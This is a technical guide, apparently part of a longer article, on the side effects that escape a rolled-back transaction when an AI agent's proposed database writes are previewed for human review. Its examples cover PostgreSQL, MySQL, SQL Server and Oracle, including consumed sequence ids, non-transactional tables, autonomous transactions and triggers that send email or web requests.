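If ROLLBACK also reset the sequence, inserts would have to wait for each other. Suppose one session inserts a customer with id 3 and keeps its transaction open while a second session inserts another customer. The second customer should get id 4 if the first transaction commits and 3 if it rolls back, so the second insert would have to wait until the first transaction ends. On a busy table, each insert would wait for all the earlier ones to finish. PostgreSQL's *Sequence Manipulation Functions* gives this as the reason for not reusing the numbers.

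In an older mode of MySQL's InnoDB engine, each INSERT locks the table's counter until the statement ends, which can make other inserts wait. MySQL's *AUTO_INCREMENT Handling in InnoDB* describes a one-row insert that has to wait while another session copies in 1,000 rows, and says that these locks limit how many sessions can insert at once. If ROLLBACK also undid changes to the counter, the lock would have to last even longer, until the end of the transaction. The default mode in MySQL 9.7 doesn't use this lock.

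In all of InnoDB's auto-increment lock modes, a rollback loses the auto-increment numbers that the transaction generated. A user asked for this to change in 2007, in MySQL's *AUTO_INCREMENT on rollback*. Hartmut Holzgraefe replied that MySQL guarantees each new number is greater than all previous ones, and can't also guarantee a series without gaps.

SQL Server's identity columns work the same way, and Microsoft's *CREATE TABLE (Transact-SQL) IDENTITY (Property)* explains that this improves performance. SQL Server's `@@IDENTITY` function returns the last id generated in the session. A rollback doesn't reset it, according to Microsoft's *@@IDENTITY (Transact-SQL)*, so a tool server that calls it after a preview gets the id of a row that no longer exists.

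An Oracle sequence also advances whether the transaction commits or rolls back. According to Oracle's *CREATE SEQUENCE*, several tables can share one sequence, so previewing an insert into one table can leave a gap in another table's ids.

Failed previews can use up ids too. In SQL Server, a failed INSERT loses its ids just as a rolled-back one does. In MySQL 9.7, the `innodb_native_foreign_keys` setting determines whether an INSERT that violates a foreign key constraint uses up an id.

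### The reviewer sees an id that the row won't have

jpka's server shows all columns of the new rows, including the id, but the documentation describes this id as illustrative. A reviewer who copies "customer 3" into a ticket would be recording a customer who never existed.

An agent can make the same mistake. After previewing the new customer, it might propose an order for customer 3. If the schema has a foreign key, PostgreSQL rejects the order. Without one, PostgreSQL saves an order that belongs to nobody. The agent should take the id from the committed row, or insert both rows in one statement so that it doesn't need to know the id:

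```sql
WITH new_customer AS (
  INSERT INTO customers (email, active)
  VALUES ('a@example.com', true)
  RETURNING id
)
INSERT INTO orders (customer_id, status)
SELECT id, 'new' FROM new_customer;
```

jpka's server checks an UPDATE or DELETE before committing it by comparing the rows from the preview with the rows from the second run. It skips this check for an INSERT. On a table with generated ids, the two sets of rows would never match because the ids change between runs, and the server would reject every insert.

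A tool server should therefore leave generated ids out of the preview or replace them with a note such as "assigned on commit". In PostgreSQL, this query finds the columns that take their values from a sequence:

```sql
SELECT column_name FROM information_schema.columns
WHERE table_schema = 'public' AND table_name = 'customers'
  AND (is_identity = 'YES' OR column_default LIKE 'nextval(%');
```

Creation times and random identifiers will also differ in the second run, so the server should treat them the same way.

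### How quickly previews can use up the available ids

Many tables store ids as signed 32-bit integers, which go up to 2,147,483,647. Previewing an INSERT that copies a million rows from another table uses about 0.05% of that range. An agent that ran ten such previews a day would use up the range in about seven months, even if nobody approved the write. The table shows how many previews each common type of id column allows, starting from an empty table.

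| Column type | Highest id | Previews of 1,000 rows | Previews of 1 million rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| `smallint` | 32,767 | 32 | 0 |
| `integer` | 2,147,483,647 | About 2.1 million | 2,147 |
| `bigint` | About 9.2 quintillion | About 9.2 quadrillion | About 9.2 trillion |

Some inserts use more than one ID number per row added. MySQL may reserve too many when it copies rows from another table, because the row count isn't available in advance. In PostgreSQL, an INSERT with an ON CONFLICT clause takes a number for each row before it checks whether the row already exists. If an agent uses this clause to add 50 products and 12 are already in the table, the preview and the approved write together use 100 numbers to add 38 rows.

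A row limit like the one on jpka's server doesn't prevent this, because the server counts the rows after inserting them. For an INSERT that copies from another table, a server can count the source rows with a SELECT first and refuse the preview if there are too many.

When the ids run out, MySQL returns a duplicate-key error, so an agent would probably be misled into looking for a duplicate in its own data. The lasting fix is to change the column to `bigint`, preferably long before the ids run out.

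### When a gap in the numbers matters

Gaps in the ids are acceptable for most tables. An id only has to be unique, and gaps also occur without previews, for example when an ordinary transaction fails.

Invoice numbers are different because people outside the database read them. Curated SQL's *Gaps in Identity Columns* quotes the SQL Server consultant Brent Ozar as saying that if order 2 is missing, accountants may suspect someone took a customer's cash, printed an invoice and then deleted it. A reader commented on Ozar's site that customers kept asking what had happened to the missing orders.

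If gaps are unacceptable, Microsoft advises keeping the current number in a separate table. In PostgreSQL, a program could fetch the next invoice number like this:

```sql
UPDATE invoice_counter SET last_number = last_number + 1
RETURNING last_number;
```

The counter is now an ordinary row, so ROLLBACK restores it and a preview leaves no gap in the invoice numbers. But the UPDATE locks that row, so nobody else can issue an invoice until the preview ends. The number in the preview may still be wrong, because someone else can issue an invoice before the approved write runs.

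An agent that tries to close the gaps itself can do real damage. Suppose it notices that the customers' ids are 1, 2, 5 and 6, and proposes setting the sequence back to 2:

```sql
SELECT setval('customers_id_seq', 2);
```

PostgreSQL applies `setval` immediately for all sessions, and a rollback doesn't undo it. Even if the reviewer rejects the proposal, the next two customers get ids 3 and 4. The third insert fails because a customer with id 5 already exists.

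Permissions can prevent this. A role needs the UPDATE privilege on a sequence to call `setval`, but only the USAGE privilege to take the next number. If the tool server's role has only USAGE, the agent can insert rows but can't reset the counter.

### Tables that ignore ROLLBACK

MySQL lets each table use a different storage engine, and some of these engines don't support transactions. The best known is MyISAM, which was the default before InnoDB and is still used in many older databases. MySQL stores changes to such tables immediately, even inside a transaction.

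Suppose an agent proposes raising all prices by 10%, and the price list is a MyISAM table. The preview raises the price of a desk lamp from 40 to 44, and ROLLBACK does not undo the change. If the reviewer rejects the proposal, the shop still charges 44. If the reviewer approves it, the server runs the UPDATE again and the price rises to 48.40, 21% above the original.

According to MySQL's *Rollback Failure for Nontransactional Tables*, the ROLLBACK produces the warning "Some non-transactional changed tables couldn't be rolled back", but the new prices are already permanent by then. A program that checks only for errors may miss this warning, so the tool server should run SHOW WARNINGS after each rollback and look for number 1196.

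The owner of the database may not know that a table has this problem. According to the MySQL 5.7 manual, the most likely cause is a table that someone wrongly believed to be transactional. This could happen if a developer asked for a transactional engine that the server didn't support.

A tool server can check the engine before it runs anything:

```sql
SELECT t.table_name, t.engine, e.transactions
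FROM information_schema.tables t
JOIN information_schema.engines e ON e.engine = t.engine
WHERE t.table_schema = 'shop';
```

The last column contains YES for an InnoDB table and NO for a MyISAM table. The server should refuse to preview a write to any table marked NO. It also has to check tables the statement doesn't name, because a trigger on an InnoDB table can write to a MyISAM log table. The simplest policy is to allow previews only if every table the application uses is transactional. An administrator can convert a table with `ALTER TABLE price_list ENGINE = InnoDB`, but this schema change needs its own review.

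PostgreSQL's ordinary tables don't have this problem, although code that commits through a second transaction can leave permanent writes there too.

### Locks that outlast the preview

When a preview rolls back, PostgreSQL releases the preview's row and table locks, but a session-level advisory lock can remain. An advisory lock is a lock on a number that the application chooses and gives meaning to. For example, a company's nightly billing program might take lock 42 when it starts, so that two copies never run at once.

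Suppose an agent previews a statement that calls a billing function, and the function takes lock 42. According to the PostgreSQL manual, as quoted by Tessl, the session still holds the lock after a rollback. The tool server returns the connection to its pool, and that night the billing program waits for lock 42, which the idle connection still holds. Golang Weekly's *The Pitfall of Using PostgreSQL Advisory Locks with Go's DB Connection Pool* describes a similar fault, in which a program takes a lock on one pooled connection and tries to release it on another. The lock stays in place, and other sessions can wait for it forever.

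Conversely, if a connection already holds lock 42 and the previewed code releases it, the rollback doesn't restore the lock, and a second billing program could start. Previews should therefore run on connections that no other part of the application uses.

A developer who writes such a function can avoid the problem with `pg_advisory_xact_lock`, which takes a lock that PostgreSQL releases at commit or rollback. The tool server can't rely on every developer having done so. It can look for leftover locks after each preview:

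```sql
SELECT * FROM pg_locks
WHERE locktype = 'advisory' AND pid = pg_backend_pid();
```

Closing the connection after every preview is safer, because PostgreSQL releases all of a session's advisory locks when the session ends. Opening a new connection takes much less time than a person needs to review the write.

### Messages and statistics from discarded writes

Some companies copy changes from PostgreSQL to other systems, such as a search index, by reading the database's log of changes. The function `pg_logical_emit_message` can add messages to this log, and its first argument determines whether the message belongs to the transaction. If the argument is false, PostgreSQL writes the message immediately, according to the manual text reproduced in *PostgreSQL 14 preview* (digoal, 2021). If a previewed function sends "prices updated" this way, the search index can receive the message even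 though the rollback undid the price change. Closing the connection doesn't prevent this, so the function has to pass true instead.

PostgreSQL's activity statistics also include writes that were rolled back. Matveychikov, in *Incorrect accounting (n_tup_ins) of non-inserted rows*, quotes a source code comment that the row counters include attempted changes "regardless of commit/abort". If an agent previews a DELETE of 40,000 customers, the table's count of deleted rows rises by 40,000, although every customer is still in the table.

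These counters can also affect maintenance. PostgreSQL automatically runs VACUUM, which clears out old row versions, after a table has received enough inserts. In *n_ins_since_vacuum stats for aborted transactions*, Imseih rolled back two inserts of 1,000 rows each, and PostgreSQL still counted them toward this threshold. Frequent previews can therefore make VACUUM run sooner. The rolled-back inserts did not count toward the threshold for refreshing the planner's statistics.

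The inflated counts matter most after an incident. Wisp's engineers used these statistics to work out how their database had lost its data. On a database with frequent previews, the same statistics could lead engineers to infer a mass deletion that never took effect.

A log of previews would let an investigator tell the two apart. jpka's server keeps one in a separate table. Each entry records the statement, the agent's reason, the row count from the preview and the number of rows committed. The server's database role can add entries but can't change or delete them. A tool server has to write each log entry outside the preview transaction, because ROLLBACK would otherwise erase it.

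## How can code called by a statement commit despite the rollback?

A trigger or function can start a second transaction while the previewed statement is still running. If the second transaction commits, its changes stay in the database, because ROLLBACK cancels only the preview transaction. An ordinary UPDATE on a table with such a trigger can cause this, even if the agent's SQL contains no COMMIT.

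Developers usually write this kind of code to keep a log. Suppose a payment fails and the application rolls back. If it saved the error message in the same transaction, the message would disappear too, and nobody could find out what went wrong. The application can keep the message by saving it in a second transaction.

### Oracle's autonomous transactions

Oracle has a built-in feature for this purpose. Oracle's *Autonomous Transactions* defines an autonomous transaction as an independent transaction that another one, the main transaction, starts. A developer marks a trigger, function or procedure with the line `PRAGMA AUTONOMOUS_TRANSACTION`. When a statement calls the marked code, four things happen:

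1. Oracle suspends the main transaction.
2. The first SQL statement in the marked code begins a new transaction, which shares no locks with the main one.
3. The code commits or rolls back. If it commits, other sessions can read its changes immediately.
4. Oracle resumes the main transaction, which can still commit or roll back.

One example in the manual has a trigger that logs salary changes. An UPDATE raises the salary of employee 116 by 5%, and a ROLLBACK follows, exactly as in a preview:

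| Moment | Salary of employee 116 | Log entry for employee 116 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the UPDATE | 2,900 | None |
| After the UPDATE | 3,045, but only in this session | From 2,900 to 3,045 |
| After ROLLBACK | 2,900 | From 2,900 to 3,045 |

The log now records a raise that the employee never received. If a reviewer approves the write, the second run logs the same raise again. A preview of 5,000 raises would add 5,000 entries even if the reviewer rejected the write.

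These entries correctly record attempts, which is the use Oracle suggests for such triggers, but they mislead anyone who reads the log as a history of the data. The simplest remedy is to run previews under their own database user and have the trigger store the user's name, so auditors can filter out the previews.

Autonomous code can also change the data itself. The manual's `raise_salary` function adds an amount to a salary and commits. If an agent previewed a call that added 100 to a salary of 2,900, the salary would still be 3,000 after the rollback, and the approved run would raise it to 3,100. Another example is a trigger that drops a table whenever someone inserts a row into a log. Previewing the INSERT would drop the table, and ROLLBACK would not restore it.

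Even a SELECT can write in this way. In another example, a query looks up an employee's name and passes it to an autonomous function, which saves the name in a table. The function runs with its owner's permissions, so a user who can only read the tables could still cause the write if allowed to call the function.

A tool server that looks for such changes before the rollback must use an isolation level that lets it see them. A query in the preview returns the new log entry under Read Committed, Oracle's default, but not under Serializable, even though the entry is already permanent.

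### Loopback connections in PostgreSQL

PostgreSQL has no autonomous transactions, as Pettus and Lane explained in *Nested Stored Procedures*. Developers imitate them by having the database open a second connection to itself, called a loopback connection, which has its own transaction.

The usual tool is dblink, an extension that sends SQL to another PostgreSQL database or back to the same one. Suppose a trigger function on the price list contains this line:

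```sql
PERFORM dblink_exec('dbname=shop',
  'INSERT INTO price_log VALUES (17, 40, 44)');
```

According to PostgreSQL's *dblink_exec*, the function opens a connection just for this command if its first argument describes one. That connection autocommits, so the INSERT is permanent as soon as it finishes. In *Nested transaction workaround?*, Tom Lane pointed out that dblink's transactions stay committed even if the caller rolls back, and Sidney-Woollett then compared this to Oracle's feature.

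Code can also use dblink to open a persistent connection and start a second transaction on it with BEGIN. That transaction stays open until the code ends it or the connection closes. The preview's ROLLBACK does neither, so the second transaction can keep its locks after the preview has finished. Closing the preview's own connection also closes the dblink connection, which releases the locks.

Other methods achieve the same result. *PostgreSQL Autonomous Transaction* (2013) describes a trigger that logs every attempt to update a critical table, using a proxy that connects back to the current database. Extensions such as pg_background let a function pass SQL to a background worker, a separate PostgreSQL process with its own transaction. In *Implementing Autonomous Transactions in Postgres*, the PostgreSQL support company CYBERTEC compared several methods and found none perfect, but preferred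 dblink.

Some products based on PostgreSQL let code commit despite the rollback without a workaround. EnterpriseDB's *PRAGMA AUTONOMOUS_TRANSACTION*, from the manual for version 14 of its database, documents the same marker as Oracle's and its use in triggers. A tool server that connects to EnterpriseDB should therefore apply the precautions for both Oracle and PostgreSQL.

### Loopback linked servers in SQL Server

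SQL Server also lacks autonomous transactions. A procedure can contain its own BEGIN TRAN and COMMIT, but if the caller rolls back, SQL Server undoes the inner transaction too. Microsoft's *How to create an autonomous transaction in SQL Server 2008* gets around this with a loopback linked server. A linked server is a stored definition that lets one SQL Server send statements to another, and a loopback one points back to the same server.

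Microsoft's script inserts a duplicate key, which causes an error. It then calls a logging procedure through the loopback server and rolls back, but the error message stays in the log table. If the script calls the procedure directly, the log table is empty at the end.

The method depends on an option called `remote proc transaction promotion`. When the option is on, calling a remote procedure turns the local transaction into a distributed transaction, which covers several servers, according to Microsoft's *sp_serveroption (Transact-SQL)*. Microsoft's *Transact-SQL Distributed Transactions* says that on ROLLBACK, a coordinating service makes the linked servers roll back too.

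| Option | Call to an ordinary linked server | Call to a loopback server |
|---|---|---|
| On (default) | ROLLBACK undoes the procedure's writes | The call fails |
| Off | The writes can stay | The writes can stay |

The call in the upper right fails because a loopback server can't take part in a distributed transaction. Microsoft's *Linked Server Considerations in a Clustered SQL Server* gives error 3910 as an example and lists an exception for some INSERT ... EXECUTE statements.

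A preview could guard against permanent writes from a loopback call by opening with `BEGIN DISTRIBUTED TRANSACTION`. The option has no effect if the transaction is already distributed, so the call should return an error instead of making a permanent write. Microsoft doesn't describe this use, so a developer would have to test it on the installed version. The precaution also wouldn't stop compiled code inside SQL Server from opening its own connection, which Microsoft offers as an alternative to the linked server.

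Older systems may still use remote servers, the predecessor of linked servers. These have a separate setting, and Microsoft's *SET REMOTE_PROC_TRANSACTIONS (Transact-SQL)* says that when that setting is off, a later ROLLBACK does not undo what a remote procedure did.

### A loopback call can wait for its own caller

A second transaction that needs a row the first one has locked would normally wait until the first ended, but here the first can't end until the second has finished. In PostgreSQL, the sequence could be:

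1. The preview updates account 2 and locks its row until the rollback.
2. A trigger uses dblink to update the same row over a second connection.
3. The second session waits for the row lock.
4. The first session waits for dblink's reply, so it never reaches ROLLBACK.

Oracle detects the equivalent conflict and raises an exception in the autonomous transaction. PostgreSQL looks for a circle of sessions waiting for each other's locks. Here only the second session waits for a lock, while the first waits for a reply over a connection, so PostgreSQL finds no circle and both can wait indefinitely.

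A trigger like this would also get stuck without a preview, so its developer would probably notice the fault early. But previewing several statements together can cause a trigger to get stuck when it otherwise wouldn't. Suppose an agent adds a column to `price_log` and then changes some prices. If each statement commits separately, both succeed. In one preview transaction, the ALTER TABLE keeps `price_log` locked, and the trigger's INSERT over the second connection has to wait for the lock.

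A timeout that the tool server sets with SET applies only to its own session. The second session takes its settings from the database and the role, so an administrator can limit the wait there:

```sql
ALTER ROLE log_writer SET lock_timeout = '2s';
```

If dblink connects as `log_writer`, the INSERT then fails after two seconds. By default, dblink passes the error on, so the preview fails too.

### Foreign data wrappers

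A foreign data wrapper is a PostgreSQL extension that presents data held elsewhere as a local table. An agent may not know that a table is foreign, because the same UPDATE works on foreign and local tables. Whether ROLLBACK undoes the UPDATE depends on the wrapper.

The wrapper for other PostgreSQL databases, postgres_fdw, rolls back remote writes along with the local transaction. According to PostgreSQL's *postgres_fdw*, it opens a transaction on the remote server during the first query that uses a foreign table there, and aborts it when the local transaction aborts. This holds even if the foreign table points back to the same database. Lane recalled that a write can persist after the rollback if it is made through dblink, but not through postgres_fdw.

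Remote tables can behave differently from local ones inside a preview. The remote transaction always uses at least Repeatable Read, even if the local one uses Read Committed, so two counts of a remote table differ only through the preview's own changes. But the local statistics view doesn't show what triggers on the remote server have written to other tables there. A tool server can at least tell the reviewer which remote servers the write involved:

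```sql
SELECT server_name FROM postgres_fdw_get_connections()
WHERE used_in_xact;
```

The approved write can fail partway in a way that the preview can't show. Databases that change data together can use two-phase commit, in which they commit only after each one has guaranteed that it can. postgres_fdw doesn't support this for its remote transactions. Suppose a write moves 50 lamps from a local stock table to a remote one. If the connection fails at the wrong moment during the commit, one table can have the change and the other not, even though the preview showed both changes succeeding.

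Wrappers for other systems can only undo what those systems can undo. Redis, for example, can't roll back a command it has run. A wrapper for Redis could send each write immediately, but then the write would survive the rollback. It could also hold the writes until commit, but then the preview would not test them. Before allowing previews on a foreign table, a developer should read that wrapper's manual and try a rollback on an unimportant row.

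### The change to read-only mode in PostgreSQL 19

Some tool servers run an agent's queries in a read-only transaction to stop them from changing data. Before version 19, postgres_fdw did not pass this mode on to the remote server, so a query could still change data there. Fujita (2025) demonstrated this in *Options to control remote transactions’ access/deferrable modes in postgres_fdw*. His remote table held the words "foo" and "bar", and a view on it called a function that doubled each word. When he read the view through a foreign table in a read-only transaction, PostgreSQL returned "foofoo" and "barbar" and also changed the stored words.

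A rollback would have undone the change, but developers have little reason to roll back a transaction they have declared read-only. In version 19, postgres_fdw opens the remote transaction in read-only mode too, so the function's UPDATE fails. PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* list this change as an incompatibility. Earlier versions still allow the UPDATE.

Fujita first proposed an optional setting. Lane objected that a lot of code would then have to work correctly under either setting, and Fujita dropped the option. A tool server therefore only needs to check the version.

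The new rule has an exception for login triggers, which run on the remote server when a session starts there. They can write even if the local transaction is read-only. Rolling back doesn't undo their writes, because they run before postgres_fdw begins the remote transaction. A login trigger runs once per connection, and postgres_fdw normally keeps its connections open for reuse. But if the tool server closes its own connection after each preview, as a precaution against leftover locks, the trigger will run for every preview that uses the remote server. This is a minor nuisance if the trigger only records logins.

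The rule also doesn't cover dblink, which Fujita suggests for anyone who still needs to write to another server from a read-only transaction. Read-only mode therefore doesn't stop a function from writing to another server through dblink.

### Procedures that contain COMMIT

A PostgreSQL procedure can contain COMMIT, for example to save its work after every 1,000 accounts it closes. The example procedure in PostgreSQL's *Transaction Management* inserts the numbers 0 to 9 one at a time, commits after each even number and rolls back after each odd one. When a client calls this procedure outside a transaction block, five rows remain.

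Inside a preview, PostgreSQL inserts the 0, then stops at the first COMMIT with the error "invalid transaction termination". A user named Rob posted a trace showing BEGIN, CALL and then this error. The preview transaction has failed, and ROLLBACK removes the row. The rule protects the data, but the preview doesn't show the reviewer what the procedure would do with the other nine numbers.

The message is also easy to misunderstand. Yugabyte's *commit in user defined subprograms* shows the same error in the company's PostgreSQL-compatible database and describes the text as giving no clue about the cause. An agent might then run the call outside a transaction block, as it might with other statements that PostgreSQL refuses inside one. The tool server should therefore recognize the error by its code, 2D000, and report that it can't preview the procedure. A developer can make previews possible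 by moving the work for one batch into a separate procedure without a COMMIT.

Oracle has no such protection. A procedure not marked autonomous shares the caller's transaction, so a COMMIT inside it makes the previewed write permanent.

### Finding such code before allowing previews

In Oracle, autonomous code can be identified only by reading its source, according to Morgan's Library's *Oracle Pragma Autonomous Transaction*, which gives this search:

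```sql
SELECT DISTINCT owner, name FROM dba_source
WHERE UPPER(text) LIKE '%AUTONOMOUS_TRANSACTION%';
```

In PostgreSQL, an administrator can search the function sources and then list the installed extensions and foreign servers:

```sql
SELECT oid::regprocedure FROM pg_proc
WHERE prosrc ILIKE '%dblink%' OR prosrc ILIKE '%pg_background%';
SELECT extname FROM pg_extension;
SELECT srvname, srvoptions FROM pg_foreign_server;
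```

In SQL Server, the relevant linked servers are those with transaction promotion turned off:

```sql
SELECT name, data_source FROM sys.servers
WHERE is_linked = 1
  AND is_remote_proc_transaction_promotion_enabled = 0;
```

After finding a function that uses dblink, the administrator also has to search for that function's name. If `log_event` uses dblink, a hundred triggers may call it without containing the word "dblink" themselves.

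The searches can also miss code. A function can build another function's name from fragments while it runs. PostgreSQL stores the body of some newer SQL functions outside `prosrc`. A function in an unrestricted language such as PL/Python can open any connection, or send mail, without using either search term. The searches don't cover code on a remote server, and Microsoft's *MSSQLSERVER_7391* advises administrators to check whether a view, procedure or trigger there points to another server.

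A test can find some of what the searches miss. The administrator runs typical writes on a copy of the database, rolls them back, then opens a new connection and compares all the tables with their earlier contents. The copy must have no network access to production, because a trigger whose connection string contains the production address would otherwise write to the live database even when it runs on the copy.

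## Which triggers and functions act outside the database during a preview?

ROLLBACK can't undo anything that a trigger or function has already done outside the database. Code that contacts another system while the statement runs may send an email, charge a card or write a file before the preview ends. But if the code only adds a row to a transactional table for another program to act on after the commit, ROLLBACK removes the row and nothing happens outside the database.

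The agent's SQL doesn't show which of these will happen. An UPDATE that changes an order's status looks the same whether or not a trigger emails the customer. jpka lists such triggers among the limitations of sw-postgres-mcp and advises operators to treat the preview itself as having side effects if a table has such a trigger.

### Two ways to send a web request from PostgreSQL

Two PostgreSQL extensions, pgsql-http and pg_net, let SQL code send web requests. A trigger that tells a mail service about a changed order could use either of these calls:

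```sql
-- pgsql-http
PERFORM http_post('https://mail.example/send',
  jsonb_build_object('order', NEW.id, 'status', NEW.status)::text,
  'application/json');

-- pg_net
PERFORM net.http_post('https://mail.example/send',
  jsonb_build_object('order', NEW.id, 'status', NEW.status));
```

The calls look alike, but only the second is safe in a preview.

pgsql-http sends the request immediately and waits for the reply, by default for up to five seconds. Its developer wrote it for triggers that call web services, according to the introduction in Debian's *PostgreSQL HTTP Client*, which also has a section called "Why This is a Bad Idea". One of the reasons is that a slow web service holds up the SQL statement. Pigsty's *http*, a page from a PostgreSQL distribution, adds that the transaction can hold its locks during the wait.

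pg_net doesn't start a request until the transaction commits, according to Supabase's *pg_net*. The function adds a row to a table called `net.http_request_queue`, and a background worker regularly checks the table and sends the requests it finds. The worker can't see uncommitted rows, so a preview's requests disappear with the rollback. They leave only a gap in the queue's ids.

Supabase calls pg_net asynchronous, which means that the statement doesn't wait for the reply. Some asynchronous functions still send their request immediately, so a function isn't safe to preview just because it's asynchronous.

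The queue can also improve the preview. Before ROLLBACK, a tool server with permission to read the table can list what the write would send:

```sql
SELECT url, convert_from(body, 'UTF8') FROM net.http_request_queue;
```

The list may include a few committed requests from other sessions that the worker hasn't sent yet, so the server should compare it with the queue before the write.

### Previewing a change to 500 orders

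Suppose a shop's delivery company is on strike, and an agent proposes marking 500 orders as delayed. A trigger runs once for each changed order and calls the mail service to notify the customer. The reviewer notices that 200 of the orders are for in-person pickup and rejects the write.

| Trigger uses | Emails sent by the preview | Total if the reviewer rejects | Total if the reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|---|
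| pgsql-http | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| pg_net | 0 | 0 | 500 |

With pgsql-http, 200 customers have received an email about an order change that was never saved in the database. If the reviewer had approved the write, all 500 would have received the same email twice.

The row limits on jpka's server wouldn't prevent this, because the emails go out while the server is still counting the rows. Even a write that the server refuses for exceeding the upper limit would already have sent its emails.

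A timeout can make the result more confusing. In *How to increase invocations & scaling when calling Lambda from RDS*, a user who called cloud functions from PostgreSQL on AWS, one row at a time, measured about 900 calls a minute. At that speed, 500 emails would take 33 seconds, but jpka's server stops a statement after 10 seconds by default. The preview would fail after about 150 emails, and the agent would receive only a timeout error. If it retried, it would probably email the same 150 customers again.

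Previews of inserts can also send out wrong information. If a trigger emails each new customer a customer number, the preview sends a number that the committed row won't have.

### Cloud functions, web requests and mail in other databases

AWS Lambda runs small programs on request, and AWS's managed databases can call it from SQL. AWS suggests using a trigger on a customer table to start a Lambda program, for example to send a welcome email.

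Pachot, writing for the database consultancy dbi services, tested such a trigger on Aurora MySQL in December 2020. He opened a transaction, changed a value from 1 to 42 and rolled back, but the Lambda log still contained the change to 42. In a second test, the log entry appeared about half a minute before he committed, so the call doesn't wait for the commit. He used the asynchronous form of the call both times.

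Aurora MySQL version 3 no longer has the procedure that Pachot used. AWS's *Invoking a Lambda function with an Aurora MySQL native function* describes its replacements, `lambda_sync` and `lambda_async`. They also call Lambda from inside the trigger, so a rollback should not undo their calls either. A developer can confirm this by repeating Pachot's test with them.

The SQL Server procedure described in Microsoft's *sp_invoke_external_rest_endpoint (Transact-SQL)* sends a web request and returns the reply to the code that called it. The other service has therefore handled the request before that code continues, and ROLLBACK can't undo the request. The procedure is off by default in SQL Server 2025 but on by default in Azure SQL Database, Microsoft's hosted version.

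Database Mail, SQL Server's email feature, is safer because a rollback also removes the queued email. Microsoft's *Database Mail* explains that the procedure `sp_send_dbmail` adds a request to a queue, and a separate program delivers the email. The queue belongs to Service Broker, SQL Server's messaging system, and Microsoft's *Transactional Messaging* says that rolling back a transaction also rolls back its messages. *SQL Test GUI Transaction workaround*, a post on the support site of the software company Redgate, describes a user who discovered this by accident when a testing tool rolled back each test and the queued email disappeared.

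Sybase's database ASE lets the developer choose whether a message depends on the transaction that sends it. It does under the default setting, `simple`. Under `none`, according to Sybase, the message goes out even if the transaction rolls back. A tool server for ASE has to check this setting before each preview, because the same trigger can be safe on one connection and unsafe on another.

Oracle's `UTL_HTTP` package sends web requests as the code runs, and its `UTL_FILE` package writes files on the database server. `ROLLBACK` does not undo the requests or the file writes. Pachot contrasts Lambda calls with Oracle's Advanced Queuing, which keeps messages in a database table and so can include them in the transaction.

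A rollback doesn't undo writes to files. In MySQL, `SELECT ... INTO OUTFILE` saves a query's result in a file and fails if that file already exists. If an agent previews a procedure that exports a report this way, the preview creates the file and the approved run then fails. PostgreSQL's `COPY ... TO` overwrites an existing file, so a preview could replace last month's report with data that the rollback discards. Both commands need special permissions, which a tool server's role shouldn't have.

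| Route | During the preview | After ROLLBACK |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL, pgsql-http | Sends the request | Request stays sent |
| PostgreSQL, pg_net | Adds a row to a queue | Nothing sent |
| Aurora MySQL, Lambda calls | Start the cloud function | Function has run |
| SQL Server, external REST procedure | Sends the request | Request stays sent |
| SQL Server, Database Mail | Adds a message to a queue | Nothing sent |
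| Oracle, `UTL_HTTP` and `UTL_FILE` | Send the request or write the file | Effect remains |
| Oracle, Advanced Queuing | Adds a message to a queue by default | Nothing sent |

### Finding the code that makes these calls

In PostgreSQL, an administrator can list every trigger that someone has added, with the function it runs:

```sql
SELECT t.tgrelid::regclass AS table_name, t.tgname, t.tgfoid::regprocedure
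FROM pg_trigger t WHERE NOT t.tgisinternal;
```

Somebody then has to read those functions. PostgreSQL labels functions that may have side effects as volatile, but volatile is also the default label, so filtering by it would still leave most of the functions in a typical database.

As with dblink, a search for words such as "http" or "lambda" can miss triggers that make the call through another function. AWS recommended wrapping each Lambda call in a stored procedure. In the example from AWS's *Invoking a Lambda function with an Aurora MySQL stored procedure (deprecated)*, the trigger calls a procedure named `SNS_Publish_Message`, and only that procedure contains the word "lambda".

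### Stopping the calls during a preview

If a listed trigger makes an outside call, the tool server can switch it off for the preview. In PostgreSQL, this change is part of the transaction, so ROLLBACK switches the trigger back on:

```sql
BEGIN;
ALTER TABLE orders DISABLE TRIGGER email_customer;
UPDATE orders SET status = 'delayed' WHERE carrier = 'north'
RETURNING id, status;
ROLLBACK;
```

No emails go out, but the preview is less accurate. For example, if the same trigger also extends the delivery date, the reviewer sees the old date. Developers can avoid this by putting the email in a separate trigger. The command also stops other sessions from writing to the table until the rollback, and only the table's owner can run it.

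Setting `session_replication_role` to `replica` is a broader method that turns off all ordinary triggers for one session without locking any table. PostgreSQL also uses triggers to enforce foreign keys, so this setting turns off foreign-key checks and cascades too. A preview of deleting the eight test customers in jpka's shop would leave out the 320 orders that a cascade deletes with them.

Leaving the trigger on but telling its function that this is a preview keeps the rest of its work. The tool server can run `SET LOCAL app.preview = 'on'` after BEGIN, and the function can read the setting before it makes a call. Aurora PostgreSQL suits this method because its Lambda function has a `DryRun` mode, which according to AWS tests access without running the Lambda program:

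```sql
PERFORM aws_lambda.invoke('email_customer'::text, to_json(NEW),
  invocation_type := CASE
    WHEN current_setting('app.preview', true) = 'on' THEN 'DryRun'
    ELSE 'Event' END);
```

The preview would then also reveal a missing permission to call Lambda. But the method works only if every function checks the setting, and a new trigger written by a developer who doesn't know about it will send its emails during a preview. The server should use SET LOCAL, which lasts only until the transaction ends. A plain SET before BEGIN would stay in effect on the connection, and a later approved write on the same connection would send no notifications.

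Permissions can block outside calls even if a developer forgets about previews. In PostgreSQL, the preview can use a role that isn't allowed to run the functions of pgsql-http. A trigger that calls one then fails with an error, and no email is sent. The approved write needs a different role that has the permission. The restriction doesn't stop a function marked `SECURITY DEFINER`, which runs with its owner's permissions. On Aurora MySQL, an administrator can revoke the `AWS_LAMBDA_ACCESS` role from the preview's user, but MySQL runs a trigger with the permissions of whoever defined it, so the call may still succeed.

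Blocking network traffic stops calls that the other methods miss. But a firewall around the database server can't easily distinguish a preview from ordinary work, and would also block emails triggered by approved writes, so it suits a copy of the database better than the live one. Newer versions of pgsql-http allow a narrower block, because an administrator can give one role its own network settings, according to *PostgreSQL HTTP Client*, Ecosyste.ms' copy of the extension's introduction. The administrator could block only previews by sending the preview role's requests to a proxy that refuses everything. This only affects requests made through pgsql-http, and a function can change the setting back.

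Lists of allowed destinations don't always stop a preview from acting outside the database. Azure SQL Database can contact only certain Microsoft services by default, but these include Azure Communication Services, which sends email and text messages.

### Sending messages from an outbox table

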